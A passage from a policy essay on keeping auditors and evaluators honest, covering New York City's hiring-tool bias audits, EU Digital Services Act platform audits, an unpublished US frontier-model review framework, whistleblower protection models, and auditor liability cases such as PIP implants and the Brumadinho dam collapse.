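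The advisers in this experiment could not get rid of their conflict of interest. In later experiments, Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict, and more of them refused when they would have had to disclose it. Publishing conflicts may therefore work best where an overseer can still turn down the client or sell the shares. It also matters what the reader can do about a conflict. An estimator could only guess how much to subtract, but a regulator can appoint somebody else.

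### New York City's bias audits

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require published bias audits of commercial hiring software. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools to hire an independent auditor every year and post a summary of the results on their websites. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each race and sex. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city sets no minimum and relies largely on job applicants to read the audits and decide where to apply.

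In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for these documents in late 2023 as a determined applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that are supposed to tell applicants about the software.

These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, for instance by counting for more than any other factor. Each employer decides whether its own tool does, so two employers with identical software can decide differently. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law didn't apply, might have hidden the page, or might be ignoring the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law did not apply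 to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that fail to.

The employers that did publish may also have been the ones with favorable results. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports were below 0.8. Yet people in the audit industry told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market fall below that level, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. A lawyer might well recommend withholding the audit, because the city's fines come to at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant win a discrimination case worth much more.

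In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. More than half contained at least one ratio below 0.8, so employers did not hide every bad result. But 83 per cent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. If these applicants resembled the others, 28 per cent of the ratios were below 0.8. In the extreme case, where they all belonged to one group, 70 per cent could have been.

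Publishing methods exposed some very weak work. Some auditors used invented test data, and in at least one case generated the applicants' scores at random. Another auditor gave tools a "pass" even where it lacked data on most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. The city keeps no central collection of audits, and some employers replaced last year's audit with the new one at the same web address, which makes it hard to compile an auditor's record.

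In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's consumer department, which is responsible for enforcing the law. The department had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They also made test calls to the city's helpline, and 75 per cent never reached the department.

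The gap between one problem and 17 looks more like neglect or lack of skill than capture. Department staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The Comptroller's review checked the regulator's work, and publication made this easier because the reviewers could start from the same documents as the department. The department has accepted most of the recommendations.

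### What Europe's platform audits revealed

The European Union's Digital Services Act has produced a much larger body of public audits. Online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must hire an independent auditor every year and publish the report. The first 19 reports appeared in late 2024. Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, wrote 17 of them, according to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*

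Zornetta (2026) reports in *Beyond Self-Reporting* that the auditors found material inaccuracies in nearly all the platforms' disclosures about how they moderate content. But the auditors also had to describe their methods in their reports, so researchers could see how little support some of the auditors' opinions had.

Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY's Facebook report often copied the text of the law as the standard for judging compliance, adding Meta's own definitions where Meta had supplied them. Under its contract, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. Meta could therefore help set the standard for its own audit. For example, the law forbids advertising based on profiling to users whom a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. EY accepted a definition of a user's age as whatever age the user had stated.

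*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) compared the audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. EY said it had validated YouTube's method for telling minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy", but gave no accuracy figure, and reached a positive conclusion. KPMG admitted that it could not get enough evidence on whether TikTok's users had real control over their recommendations throughout the year, and reached a negative conclusion. Solarova and colleagues saw a pattern in which auditors who admitted limits reached negative conclusions and those who made unsupported claims reached positive ones. Four reports are a small sample, and the confidential versions may contain the missing figures. Still, the published reports would give a platform a reason to prefer auditors who don't discuss their doubts.

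Auditors also left gaps where the public had most reason to want an answer. EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook because the European Commission was investigating the company. The auditors argued that the Commission might have evidence they had not seen. Albert suspects that they also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. Holznagel finds nothing in the Act that allows an auditor to skip a duty for this reason.

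FTI Consulting, which audited the social network X, did give opinions on duties under investigation. It was the only auditor to reach negative conclusions on how a platform assessed and reduced risks to society. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on those duties, and for the second year hired BDO, which followed the industry's practice of withholding opinions on duties under investigation. Of the 19 platforms, only X and the shopping site AliExpress changed auditors. X may have had other reasons for the change, which the Act allows. But FTI lost the client after a critical report, as the strict firm did in the earlier $2m example, and publication made the loss visible without preventing it.

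FTI was not always stricter than the Commission. Zornetta notes that FTI judged X to be giving researchers proper access to public data, while the Commission alleged the opposite in its preliminary charges. A public list of such contradictions, with the final outcome of each, would begin to show how accurate platform auditors are.

Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026), who work at KPMG, report in *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* that negative opinions in audits under the Act fell from 11 per cent in the first year to 6 per cent in the second, while positive ones rose from 72 to 79 per cent. They see this as improved compliance, but more lenient auditing would produce the same figures. The shares of positive, qualified and negative opinions add up to 100 per cent, so they apparently leave out every duty on which an auditor reached no conclusion.

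### The unpublished American framework

The United States government, by contrast, had no plans to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary process in which developers would give the government a model up to 30 days before release. Officials presented a draft of the framework to Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August. Semafor pointed out that companies that were not at the briefing might have to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms.

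Forlini could not establish whether the reason was national security, a wish to avoid outside comment or something else. There is a reasonable security case for keeping parts of such a framework confidential. Test questions lose their value once developers have seen them. A detailed finding on how a model helped someone break into a power station would partly serve as instructions for others. Publication could show foreign governments which dangerous abilities American testers can't detect. Developers will also hand over unreleased models more readily if their designs stay private.

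These arguments apply mainly to test questions and some findings. They are much weaker for the rules on which models qualify, who sees the results and what happens when a model does badly. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other groups, from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, made a similar argument in a letter to the president. They accepted that the government might have to withhold parts of the framework, but wanted it to publish the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They also warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could encourage regulatory capture and disadvantage smaller developers.

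The critics have the stronger argument about the rules. The review is officially voluntary, but in June the government effectively took two Anthropic models off the market by imposing export controls. When officials have that much power and their criteria are secret, an outsider can't tell a security decision from a favour or a punishment. The American testing centre has also stopped publishing its safety reports, so its methods and findings aren't open to the kind of check the Comptroller made in New York.

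### Redaction and delay

Redaction is one compromise, but the person redacting may remove what is embarrassing along with what is dangerous. The Digital Services Act addresses this by letting a platform cut confidential material from the public version but requiring it to send regulators the complete report and its reasons for each cut. That works if the regulator is trustworthy. When the overseer is a government office, a judge or inspector from outside the office should compare the two versions. That reviewer could publish the number of cuts and the general reason for each, and restore any passage that would harm only someone's reputation.

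Delayed publication suits material that is dangerous for only a limited time. An evaluator could release test questions once she has stopped using them, and details of a security fault once the developer has fixed it. To show that she hasn't altered the report in the meantime, she could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the full text on the day she signs it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a word. Delay also eases the problem in Prat's model, because readers would see the verdict at about the time they learned whether it was right.

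The law should set the release date for findings in advance, because otherwise an office that dislikes a finding can postpone it indefinitely. When a model already in use has a serious fault, its users need a short warning at once, even if the proof comes later.

### Insiders as a check on overseers

Publication reveals only what an overseer has put in writing and cannot withhold. If an evaluator changes "disables monitoring" to "minor logging irregularities" before she signs a report, the published version will contain only the milder phrase, though her colleagues may have seen both. At KPMG in 2017, the firm's own staff told its leaders that colleagues had again obtained the regulator's inspection list.

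A colleague who speaks up risks her career, especially in a field with few employers. Laws can forbid retaliation, as California's AB 1405 does for employees of AI auditors who report violations to the state. But a manager can still retaliate by leaving someone out of the best projects or giving a lukewarm reference, and the motive is hard to prove in court. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) examines how a principal should use reports when she can't fully protect the people who make them.

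In their model, an agent may be corrupt, a monitor knows whether he is, and the principal decides whether to investigate. The agent sees only whether an investigation follows, not what the monitor said, and he can threaten in advance to punish her if one does. If the principal investigates every accusation and nothing else, an investigation proves that the monitor accused him. The agent can then silence her with a threat he never has to carry out, because she stays quiet and no investigation follows.

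The principal can weaken the threat by sometimes investigating when nobody has complained. An investigation then no longer reveals whether the monitor complained, so an agent who carries out his threat will sometimes punish a monitor who stayed silent. This burdens the agent if punishing people takes effort or exposes him to legal action. The principal should also sometimes leave an accusation uninvestigated, as a numerical example shows.

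### A worked example

Suppose a manager at an evaluation institute can soften reports in return for favours worth 5 points to him. If he is investigated, he loses 10 points if he is guilty and nothing if he is honest. A tester on his team knows the truth and can tell an outside inspector. If the manager is guilty, the tester gets 4 points from an investigation if she reported him and 1 point if she covered for him. He loses 20 points for each point of harm he does to her. These payoffs come from one of Chassang and Padró i Miquel's illustrations.

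The table compares two policies for the inspector. A "clean report" is a statement by the tester that nothing is wrong.

| What the manager does | Investigate every accusation and no clean reports | Investigate 55% of accusations and 6% of clean reports |
|---|---|---|
| Stays honest | 0 | 0 |
| Softens reports and lets the tester talk | 5 − 10 = −5 | 5 − 5.5 = −0.5 |
| Softens reports and threatens the tester | 5 − 0 = 5 | 5 − 5.8 = −0.8 |

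Under the apparently tougher policy, the manager can keep the tester quiet by threatening slightly more than 4 points of harm, and he keeps his 5 points. Under the milder policy, he would have to threaten about 4.4 points of harm, and an investigation would still follow in 6 per cent of cases. In those cases he would lose 10 points from the investigation and another 87 from carrying out the threat. His average loss of 5.8 points would exceed his 5-point gain, so he does better to stay honest.

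The inspector could act on every accusation and still protect the tester, but she would have to investigate more than 10 per cent of clean reports. If she ignores some accusations, she can disturb fewer honest managers without an investigation revealing any more about who talked. The policy that works here with the fewest investigations is to investigate half of the accusations and 5.2 per cent of the clean reports.

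Legal protection and random investigation can partly replace each other, because a law that makes retaliation riskier reduces the number of investigations needed to protect informants. If the manager lost only 2 points for each point of harm to the tester, instead of 20, the inspector would have to investigate 22 per cent of clean reports.

### Ignoring accusations, and interpreting silence

Public officials would struggle to defend ignoring half of all accusations that an evaluator had hidden a dangerous result. For faults of that kind, the inspector should investigate every accusation and check more of the cases in which nobody complained, despite the higher cost. Unannounced backchecks could hide which checks were prompted by a complaint. In Gujarat, the repeats were random, so an auditor whose reading was repeated could not tell from this whether a colleague had informed on him.

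For lesser matters, Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest adding the randomness before the message reaches the principal. A regulator could survey every tester each year and have a computer change a known share of "no problem" answers to "problem" before anyone reads them. Officials would then never knowingly ignore a complaint, and any tester who reported a problem could plausibly say that the computer had changed their answer.

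The same cover also protects liars, because a tester with a grudge can accuse an honest manager with less fear that he will find out who did it. Investigations also hurt innocent people more than the worked example allows for, and if the harm is great enough, random investigations can make honesty less attractive. An inspector should therefore keep routine checks short and private, and look for evidence such as saved drafts and test logs before she punishes anyone.

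The number of complaints is a poor guide to the amount of misconduct. Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that, in the general version of their model, any given rate of complaints is consistent with any level of corruption. They cite a study of eBay in which 99.1 per cent of feedback was positive, and attribute this to users' fear of retaliation. If an AI institute has no internal complaints, its staff may have no misconduct to report or may be afraid to report it. Similarly, a New York employer that has published no audit may be exempt or may be breaking the law.

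An inspector can learn more by changing her policy in stages. She should first investigate enough clean reports that people start to complain. Then she should raise the investigation rates for accusations and clean reports in proportion, for example from 20 and 4 per cent to 40 and 8 per cent. An investigation still reveals no more about the informant than before, so testers have no new reason to keep quiet. If complaints then fall, the most likely explanation is that managers have started to behave better.

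## Liability of auditors, certifiers and officials

An evaluator can lose her job if a colleague reports that she softened a finding. A court can also make her firm pay the people harmed by the finding, which gives them a reason to investigate the overseer themselves. But liability applies only after someone has been harmed, and an auditor can't pay more than it owns.

### When damages exceed the gain from a lax report

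A lax report is one that a careful auditor would not have signed. Liability deters it if the damages the auditor expects to pay are at least as large as what it gains, G. Suppose the report raises the chance of an accident by h, the claimants win their case with probability w, the harm is D, and the auditor has assets A. The condition is then

**h × w × (the smaller of D and A) ≥ G**

In this invented example, an auditor gains $1m from a lax report by skipping tests and keeping the client. The report raises the chance of an accident from 1 to 3 per cent.

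| Situation | What the auditor expects to pay | Enough to deter? |
|---|---|---|
| The harm is $80m, the auditor can pay it all, and claimants always win | $1.6m | Yes |
| The harm is $10bn, but the auditor has only $20m | $0.4m | No |
| The harm is $80m, but claimants win only 22% of the time | $0.35m | No |
| The harm is $80m, but an insurer pays all except the first $1m | $0.02m | No |

If the harm is $10bn, the lax report costs the public an expected $200m, 500 times what the auditor expects to pay. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Once an accident is big enough to bankrupt the auditor, a bigger one costs it nothing more, so it has no financial reason to test more carefully for a $10bn disaster than for a $20m one. Companies can also make themselves poor on purpose, and Hiriart and colleagues mention firms that hide assets by spinning off subsidiaries.

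Claimants may lose because they have to prove several things. Someone harmed by an AI model might have to show that the auditor was careless, that a careful report would have stopped the release, and that the model caused the harm. If she has a 60 per cent chance of proving each, and the three are independent, her chance of proving all three is about 22 per cent.

Insurance removes the deterrent if careful and careless auditors pay the same premium, because the premium then doesn't depend on how the auditor behaves.

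### Who can sue, and for what

An auditor's client can sue over poor work because the two have a contract. If nobody else can sue, liability may push the auditor towards leniency, because a developer that hires an auditor has much more reason to sue over an unfairly harsh report than over a flattering one. That can change if the developer goes bankrupt and someone else takes over its claims.

Courts have hesitated to let outsiders sue over purely financial losses. In *Ultramares* (1931), New York's highest court rejected a negligence claim by a lender that had relied on the audited accounts of an insolvent rubber importer. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that one careless mistake could expose accountants to claims of any size from any number of people. The lender could still sue for fraud. In *Caparo* (1990), Britain's House of Lords held that auditors owed no duty of care to an investor who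 used a company's accounts to decide whether to buy its shares.

Victims of physical injury have a better chance of holding a certifier liable than people who lose only property or money. In 1998 an English appeal court let an injured passenger sue the inspector who had certified a light aircraft as fit to fly. Three years earlier, the House of Lords had rejected a claim by cargo owners against a ship inspector who let a damaged vessel sail. By this logic, a person hurt in an attack that an AI model made possible would have a stronger claim against the model's auditor than an investor in its developer would.

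The standard of liability also matters. Under strict liability, the auditor pays for an accident however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. American securities law uses both standards. If a prospectus contains a serious falsehood, the company that issued it is liable even if it took care, but the auditor can avoid liability by proving that it investigated reasonably.

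In the example, even a careful audit leaves a 1 per cent chance of an $80m accident, so strict liability would add $0.8m to the expected cost of every honest audit. A negligence rule would add nothing, provided that courts can recognise careful work. Shavell found that negligence also works somewhat better for firms with few assets, because they can avoid liability altogether by taking care. But to apply the rule, courts have to know what a careful auditor would have done, and AI auditing has few agreed standards.

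### PIP and TÜV Rheinland

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants around the world for almost two decades. To sell them in Europe, it needed a certificate from an approved private body, which it could choose and had to pay. It chose TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. From 1997 TÜV Rheinland reviewed the design file for the implants and audited PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for buying materials, making implants and recording defects.

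The design file described medical-grade silicone gel, but PIP filled many of the implants with a much cheaper industrial gel. TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, so PIP's staff could hide the industrial gel. TÜV Rheinland never had an implant tested or examined PIP's business records. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had noticed that PIP's implants ruptured unusually often. A court later sentenced the founder to four years in prison. PIP had gone bankrupt and could not pay damages, so the women sought them from the certifier, according to AP.

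TÜV Rheinland maintained that the fraud was "undetectable" (Medical Xpress, 2018), but judges in Aix-en-Provence found that TÜV Rheinland should have noticed the gap between the amount of gel PIP bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it made, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). As an invented example, a manufacturer that buys 3 tonnes of approved gel and makes 40,000 implants of 300 grams each must have got 9 tonnes from somewhere else. A certifier could have found such a gap from invoices and production records, without cutting open an implant.

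Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, and her case reached the EU Court of Justice. In February 2017 the court ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if a certifier had evidence that a device might break the rules, it had to take all the steps needed to find out. The court also held that the certifier's role is to protect patients, but that when patients could sue certifiers was a matter for national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim a few months later because nothing had alerted TÜV Rheinland to the fraud. In 2020 the same court revived a health insurer's claim, accepting that a certifier could in principle be liable to third parties.

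The French cases went differently. A court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013. An appeal court reversed that ruling in 2015, and about 1,700 women faced having to repay their compensation. In October 2018 France's highest court, the Court of Cassation, overturned the reversal and sent the case to Paris, ruling that the certifier's obligations had included checking the implants, as Reuters reported. The Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in May 2021.

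Meanwhile, according to Medical Brief's *German agency must pay up for faulty breast implants*, a court in Toulon had ordered the company to pay €3,000 each to 20,000 women in 14 countries, a total of €60m, as a deposit towards possible compensation. In February 2021 the judges in Aix-en-Provence awarded €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women. The Court of Cassation returned to the subject in January and June 2024. According to *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025), its position is that a certifier can be liable for failing to make unannounced inspections, or inspections prompted by the facts, that could have revealed the defect.

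German and French courts judged the same eight visits and reached opposite results, largely because they disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland had reason to be suspicious. Delay also weakened the deterrent, since the first damages order came 16 years after the first certificate. A manager who decided against surprise visits in 1998 could have retired before any court considered the question. European law now requires certifiers of higher-risk medical devices to make a surprise visit at least once every five years.

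### Brumadinho and TÜV SÜD

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding back mining waste collapsed at an iron mine near Brumadinho in Brazil, and the mud killed 272 people, counting two unborn babies. The mine belonged to Vale, one of the world's largest mining companies. Four months before the collapse, a Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, another German testing group, had certified the dam as stable despite documented signs of serious structural risk, according to ECCHR's *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* (2026). ECCHR is a human rights organisation that supports a criminal complaint against TÜV SÜD.

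An email from May 2018 gives unusually direct evidence of commercial pressure. In it, a TÜV SÜD engineer told colleagues that the dam would probably fail a test for liquefaction, in which wet waste suddenly flows like a liquid. He wrote that, strictly speaking, the firm could not then sign the declaration and the mine would have to stop work, but he expected Vale to press them to sign anyway. TÜV SÜD calculated a safety factor (the dam's strength divided by the load on it) of 1.09, below the minimum of 1.3 recommended by experts advising Vale. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse*, critics allege that staff adopted a new and faulty method of calculation instead of refusing to sign.

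After the collapse, the engineer told police that a Vale manager had asked him whether TÜV SÜD was going to sign, and that he had felt the contract was at risk. Brazilian prosecutors say that Vale gave the job to TÜV SÜD after another engineering firm, Tractebel, declined to sign the September declaration. If they are right, Vale replaced a strict auditor with a more obliging one, as the developer did in the earlier $2m example. TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility and says its declarations complied with Brazilian law at the time.

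No court has yet decided who was to blame for the Brumadinho dam collapse. A federal court in Minas Gerais began hearing evidence on 23 February 2026 in a case against Vale, TÜV SÜD and 15 other defendants, according to TRF6's *Linha do tempo 2026* (2026). Eleven of the 15 were people from Vale and four were from TÜV SÜD. The court has scheduled 76 sessions, the last on 17 May 2027 (Rondônia Dinâmica, *Justiça inicia audiências sobre rompimento de barragem em Brumadinho*, 2026). The judge may then send the case to a jury, Agência Brasil (2026) reports. In April 2026 Brazil's Superior Court of Justice reopened the case against Vale's former chief executive, which a lower court had dropped in 2024.

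In June the Superior Court refused to end the prosecution of engineers from both companies, according to Correio da Manhã (2026). One had argued that a Federal Police report revealed a fact missing from the indictment that could break the causal link between his conduct and the deaths. The judges unanimously rejected his appeal. Prosecutors had argued that his defence required a close look at the evidence, which belongs in a trial (MPF's *Informativo 5/2026* (2026)).

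A civil case and a criminal investigation are under way in Germany. In the civil case, more than 1,500 people are suing TÜV SÜD in Munich for about €600m, and close relatives of the dead are seeking around €680,000 each, according to *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026), published by the claimants' lawyers, Pogust Goodhead. The court is applying Brazilian law. The claimants argue that a refusal to certify the dam would have led to evacuations and kept workers out of the mine. An attempt to settle failed in 2021.

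When the hearings resumed on 2 December 2026, the main question was whether the German parent company shares responsibility for its subsidiary's work. The court called three engineers as witnesses and wants to know what data the German engineer had seen, according to Antenne Bayern's *Münchner Prozess um Dammbruch mit 270 Toten geht weiter*. The technical reports the court had ordered were still missing a week earlier, as the Catholic news agency KNA noted in *Schadenersatzprozess gegen TÜV-Süd wegen Staudammbruch geht weiter* (2026). A local subsidiary is unlikely to have €600m, so if the parent is not responsible, an international certifier could limit its losses by doing risky work through small companies.

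ECCHR's *Brumadinho-Dammbruch* reports that Munich prosecutors have been investigating a German TÜV SÜD manager on suspicion of negligent homicide since 2019 and have not decided whether to charge him. They expect to finish by early 2027. The time limit for prosecution runs out in January 2029.

### Separate investigators after an accident

Much of what the public knows about the Brumadinho declaration comes from police and prosecutors who had no part in certifying the dam. Hiriart and colleagues argue for separating investigators from inspectors in this way, using a model in which a company chooses whether to take costly precautions and an official may inspect it before any accident. If there was no inspection, or it revealed nothing, an official may investigate after an accident. The company has no assets that a court could seize to compensate victims, but it has hidden money it can use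 to bribe an inspector.

The model assumes that large bribes are disproportionately hard to hide. In an invented example, hiding a $1m payment costs $100,000 and hiding a $2m payment costs $400,000. A company that owes an official $2m can save $200,000 by making two $1m payments instead of one. It has more opportunities to split the payment if the same official handles both the inspection and the investigation.

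With two officials, the company can safely bribe the inspector only when the investigator would not find out. This leaves fewer opportunities for bribery, and each bribe has to be larger and is harder to hide. Because preventing corruption then costs less, the government can investigate accidents more often and inspect companies more often beforehand. Hiriart and colleagues conclude that tough inspection and tough prosecution should be used together, whereas policymakers often treat them as alternatives.

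They therefore doubted that a reorganisation at the US Department of Energy, which manages the clean-up of radioactive waste, was wise. One office had mainly dealt with safety standards and another with oversight and accidents, and the department moved the enforcement work of both into a single new office. The argument is theoretical, and it leaves out the knowledge that is lost when an investigator starts from nothing. An AI regulator could reduce that loss by requiring the original evaluator to hand over all her logs and drafts, without giving her any say in the conclusions.

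### Two cases where liability overshot

In June 2002 an American jury convicted Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice, because its staff had destroyed documents about Enron. A convicted firm could not audit listed companies, and within months Andersen had given up its licences. Most of the roughly 85,000 people who worked for it worldwide had no connection to Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had misdirected the jury, but by then the firm had collapsed.

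Andersen's collapse reduced the number of large international audit firms from five to four, which made the threat of destroying another one less believable. In 2005 KPMG admitted to selling fraudulent tax shelters, and prosecutors settled for $456m and a period of supervision instead of indicting the firm. They had good reason to fear that an indictment would leave only three large auditors. A sensible government will hesitate to impose a penalty that could destroy a firm in a market that small.

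The credit rating agencies escaped liability in a different way. Until July 2010, an American rule let companies quote credit ratings in a prospectus without making the agencies liable as experts. Congress abolished that exemption in the Dodd-Frank Act, so companies needed an agency's consent to include its rating, and the large agencies refused. This halted the public market for asset-backed securities (bonds that pay out from pools of loans), because a separate rule required their prospectuses to disclose ratings.

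Within days, SEC staff told Ford's finance company that they would not recommend action against it if it left the ratings out. In November 2010 they extended this promise indefinitely. Agencies kept rating the bonds and investors kept using the ratings, but the new liability had almost no effect in that market. The agencies avoided it because issuers needed them and Congress had no one to replace them.

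Other parts of the Dodd-Frank Act also increased the agencies' legal exposure. Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang found in 2015 that corporate bond ratings became lower but less informative after the Act, with more warnings about companies that did not later default. The agencies seem to have protected themselves by lowering their ratings rather than making them more accurate. Liability that punishes only missed faults could have the same effect on AI evaluators.

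### Officials who cannot be sued, and officials who fear it

Public officials seldom face the claims that private auditors do. In the United States, people can sue the federal government for its employees' negligence, but not over decisions that involve policy judgement. The employees are generally immune for acts within their jobs. In 1984 the Supreme Court applied the exception for policy judgement to bar claims over a fire that killed most of the passengers on a plane. Aviation inspectors had only spot-checked the plane's design. Investors whom Bernard Madoff defrauded also failed to recover their losses from the SEC, which had ignored repeated warnings about him.

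A legislature can limit immunity by making safety steps compulsory, because officials have no discretion to skip them. In 1988 the Supreme Court let a family sue over a polio vaccine because they alleged that officials had licensed it without first receiving required test data. If a law required an AI agency to obtain certain test results before clearing a model, a person harmed after the agency ignored that duty might have a claim. She probably would not have one if the law only told the agency to consider the risks.

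Personal liability has a serious drawback, which is that it can lead officials to delay approvals that would benefit the public. Suppose, again with invented figures, that approving a product gives the public an expected benefit of $50m but gives the official a 1 per cent chance of losing $2m in a lawsuit. She will be tempted to ask for another study, even a useless one, because approval carries an expected loss of $20,000 for her and delay costs her nothing.

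In 2012 an Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison for falsely reassuring the people of L'Aquila shortly before an earthquake killed more than 300 of them. The head of the national commission on major risks and several colleagues resigned, saying they could not work under such conditions. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014 and cut the official's sentence to two years. In 2020 Italy temporarily stopped making officials repay the state for losses from grossly negligent decisions but kept that liability for failures to act, so delaying a decision became riskier for an official than making one.

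Punishing officials for what they control makes more sense than punishing them for outcomes. An evaluator at a public institute could face a personal fine for hiding a test result, concealing job negotiations or skipping a required test. She should not be fined just because a model that passed every known test later caused harm.

### Who can sue an AI auditor now

A developer can sue its AI auditor for breach of contract, though the contract may limit damages to a small sum, such as the fee. Other people would mostly have to rely on negligence law, and courts have yet to settle what an AI auditor owes to someone it has never dealt with. Illinois's audit law does not make this easier, since only the attorney general can enforce it. An American who sued the federal testing centre over harm from a model it had examined would also face the government's immunity. If a listed developer quoted an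 auditor's opinion in a prospectus, investors might be able to sue the auditor as an expert, which could lead AI auditors to refuse consent to being quoted, as the rating agencies did.

### Safe harbours for careful work

A safe harbour protects people from certain lawsuits if they meet set conditions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing, available only to auditors that follow established best practice, "while avoiding a liability gap" that would leave victims with no one to sue. Some contributors have a stake in the outcome because they work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research or for a company that insures AI. Their reasoning is still sound, because an evaluator who could be ruined financially over an honest mistake may refuse to run the most dangerous tests, which the public needs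 most.

The effect of a safe harbour depends on what counts as good practice. TÜV Rheinland could have argued that the rules required only eight announced visits, so a safe harbour for following the rules might have protected it. A better one would also require auditors to follow up warning signs, as the EU court did, and to keep their test logs so that others can check whether they followed them up. Few such standards exist for AI. Brundage and colleagues also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB in accounting. It could revoke the accreditation of auditors that do poor work, and the government would have the final say over its standards.

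A safe harbour for developers that pass an audit is a riskier idea. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, offered certified developers a defence against some injury claims. This would encourage developers to seek certification, but it would also make a favourable report worth more to them. If a certificate protected a developer from $500m in expected claims, the developer could afford to spend far more to influence the auditor.

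### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance can partly solve the problem of limited assets. Suppose the auditor with $20m, facing a possible $10bn accident, must carry $100m of cover. If the chance of the accident is 1 per cent after a careful audit and 3 per cent after a lax one, the fair premium is $1m for a careful auditor and $3m for a lax one. The extra $2m exceeds the $1m gain from laxity, so the auditor does better to be careful.

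This works only if the insurer can tell the two kinds of audit apart before an accident. It could rerun a sample of tests, but it would need the developer's permission and some of the same scarce experts. If it can't tell the audits apart, it has to charge everyone the same premium, which removes the incentive.

A more basic obstacle, according to Brundage and colleagues, is uncertainty about whether ordinary insurance policies cover AI risks at all. They urge governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude these risks, and to require frontier developers that sell to the state to carry explicit cover.

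An industry can raise more money for compensation by pooling funds than one insurance policy can provide. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear reactor operators must buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, the operators of all reactors contribute. The total available is about $16bn, and the Act limits liability beyond that. Sharing the losses also gives each operator a reason to care about safety at other operators' reactors. AI auditors could form a similar pool, but three small firms could not raise much money, so developers would have to supply most of it.

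### Would auditors leave the market?

The strongest objection to making AI auditors liable is that the few qualified ones might stop working. TÜV SÜD no longer offers dam safety inspections, according to Insurance Journal's *TÜV SÜD Hit by ‘Significant Damages’ Claim in Germany* (2021), and the Italian commissioners resigned. The rating agencies, however, never stopped rating bonds. The public is also better off without certificates from a firm that leaves because it can't do the work safely. The greater danger is that large firms with good lawyers stay while careful non-profit evaluators leave, because even a lawsuit they won could bankrupt them.

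Germany offers a possible compromise. After the Wirecard scandal, it raised the limit on damages for ordinary negligence by auditors of listed companies from €4m to €16m, and removed the limit for gross negligence. An AI law could similarly limit damages for honest mistakes to a multiple of the audit fee and set no limit for auditors who knowingly hide a fault. The auditor could then insure against its mistakes, but its insurer should be allowed to reject claims for deliberate concealment.

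If liability were limited to ten times a $2m fee, the auditor in the first example would still expect to pay only $0.4m for a lax report, less than the $1m it gains. A regulator could add a penalty that doesn't depend on an accident. If unannounced backchecks had a 20 per cent chance of exposing the report, and exposure brought a $4m fine, the auditor would expect to lose another $0.8m. Its total expected loss of $1.2m would then exceed its gain, which would be enough to deter it.

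## Public authorities that license products, developers or auditors

A developer that dislikes a licensing official's decision can't take its application to a rival agency, so the official doesn't face the pressure to keep clients that made New York's garages lenient. But others set her budget and deadlines, a minister may want a particular answer, and the public will want someone to blame if an approved product kills people. These pressures can make her too strict as well as too lenient.

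### Why harmful approvals attract more blame

A licensing official can be wrong in two ways, and the public usually notices only one of them.

| | The product is dangerous | The product is safe |
|---|---|---|
| **She approves it** | Harmful approval: it hurts people, who can name the product and the agency that cleared it | Correct approval: people benefit and seldom think of the agency |
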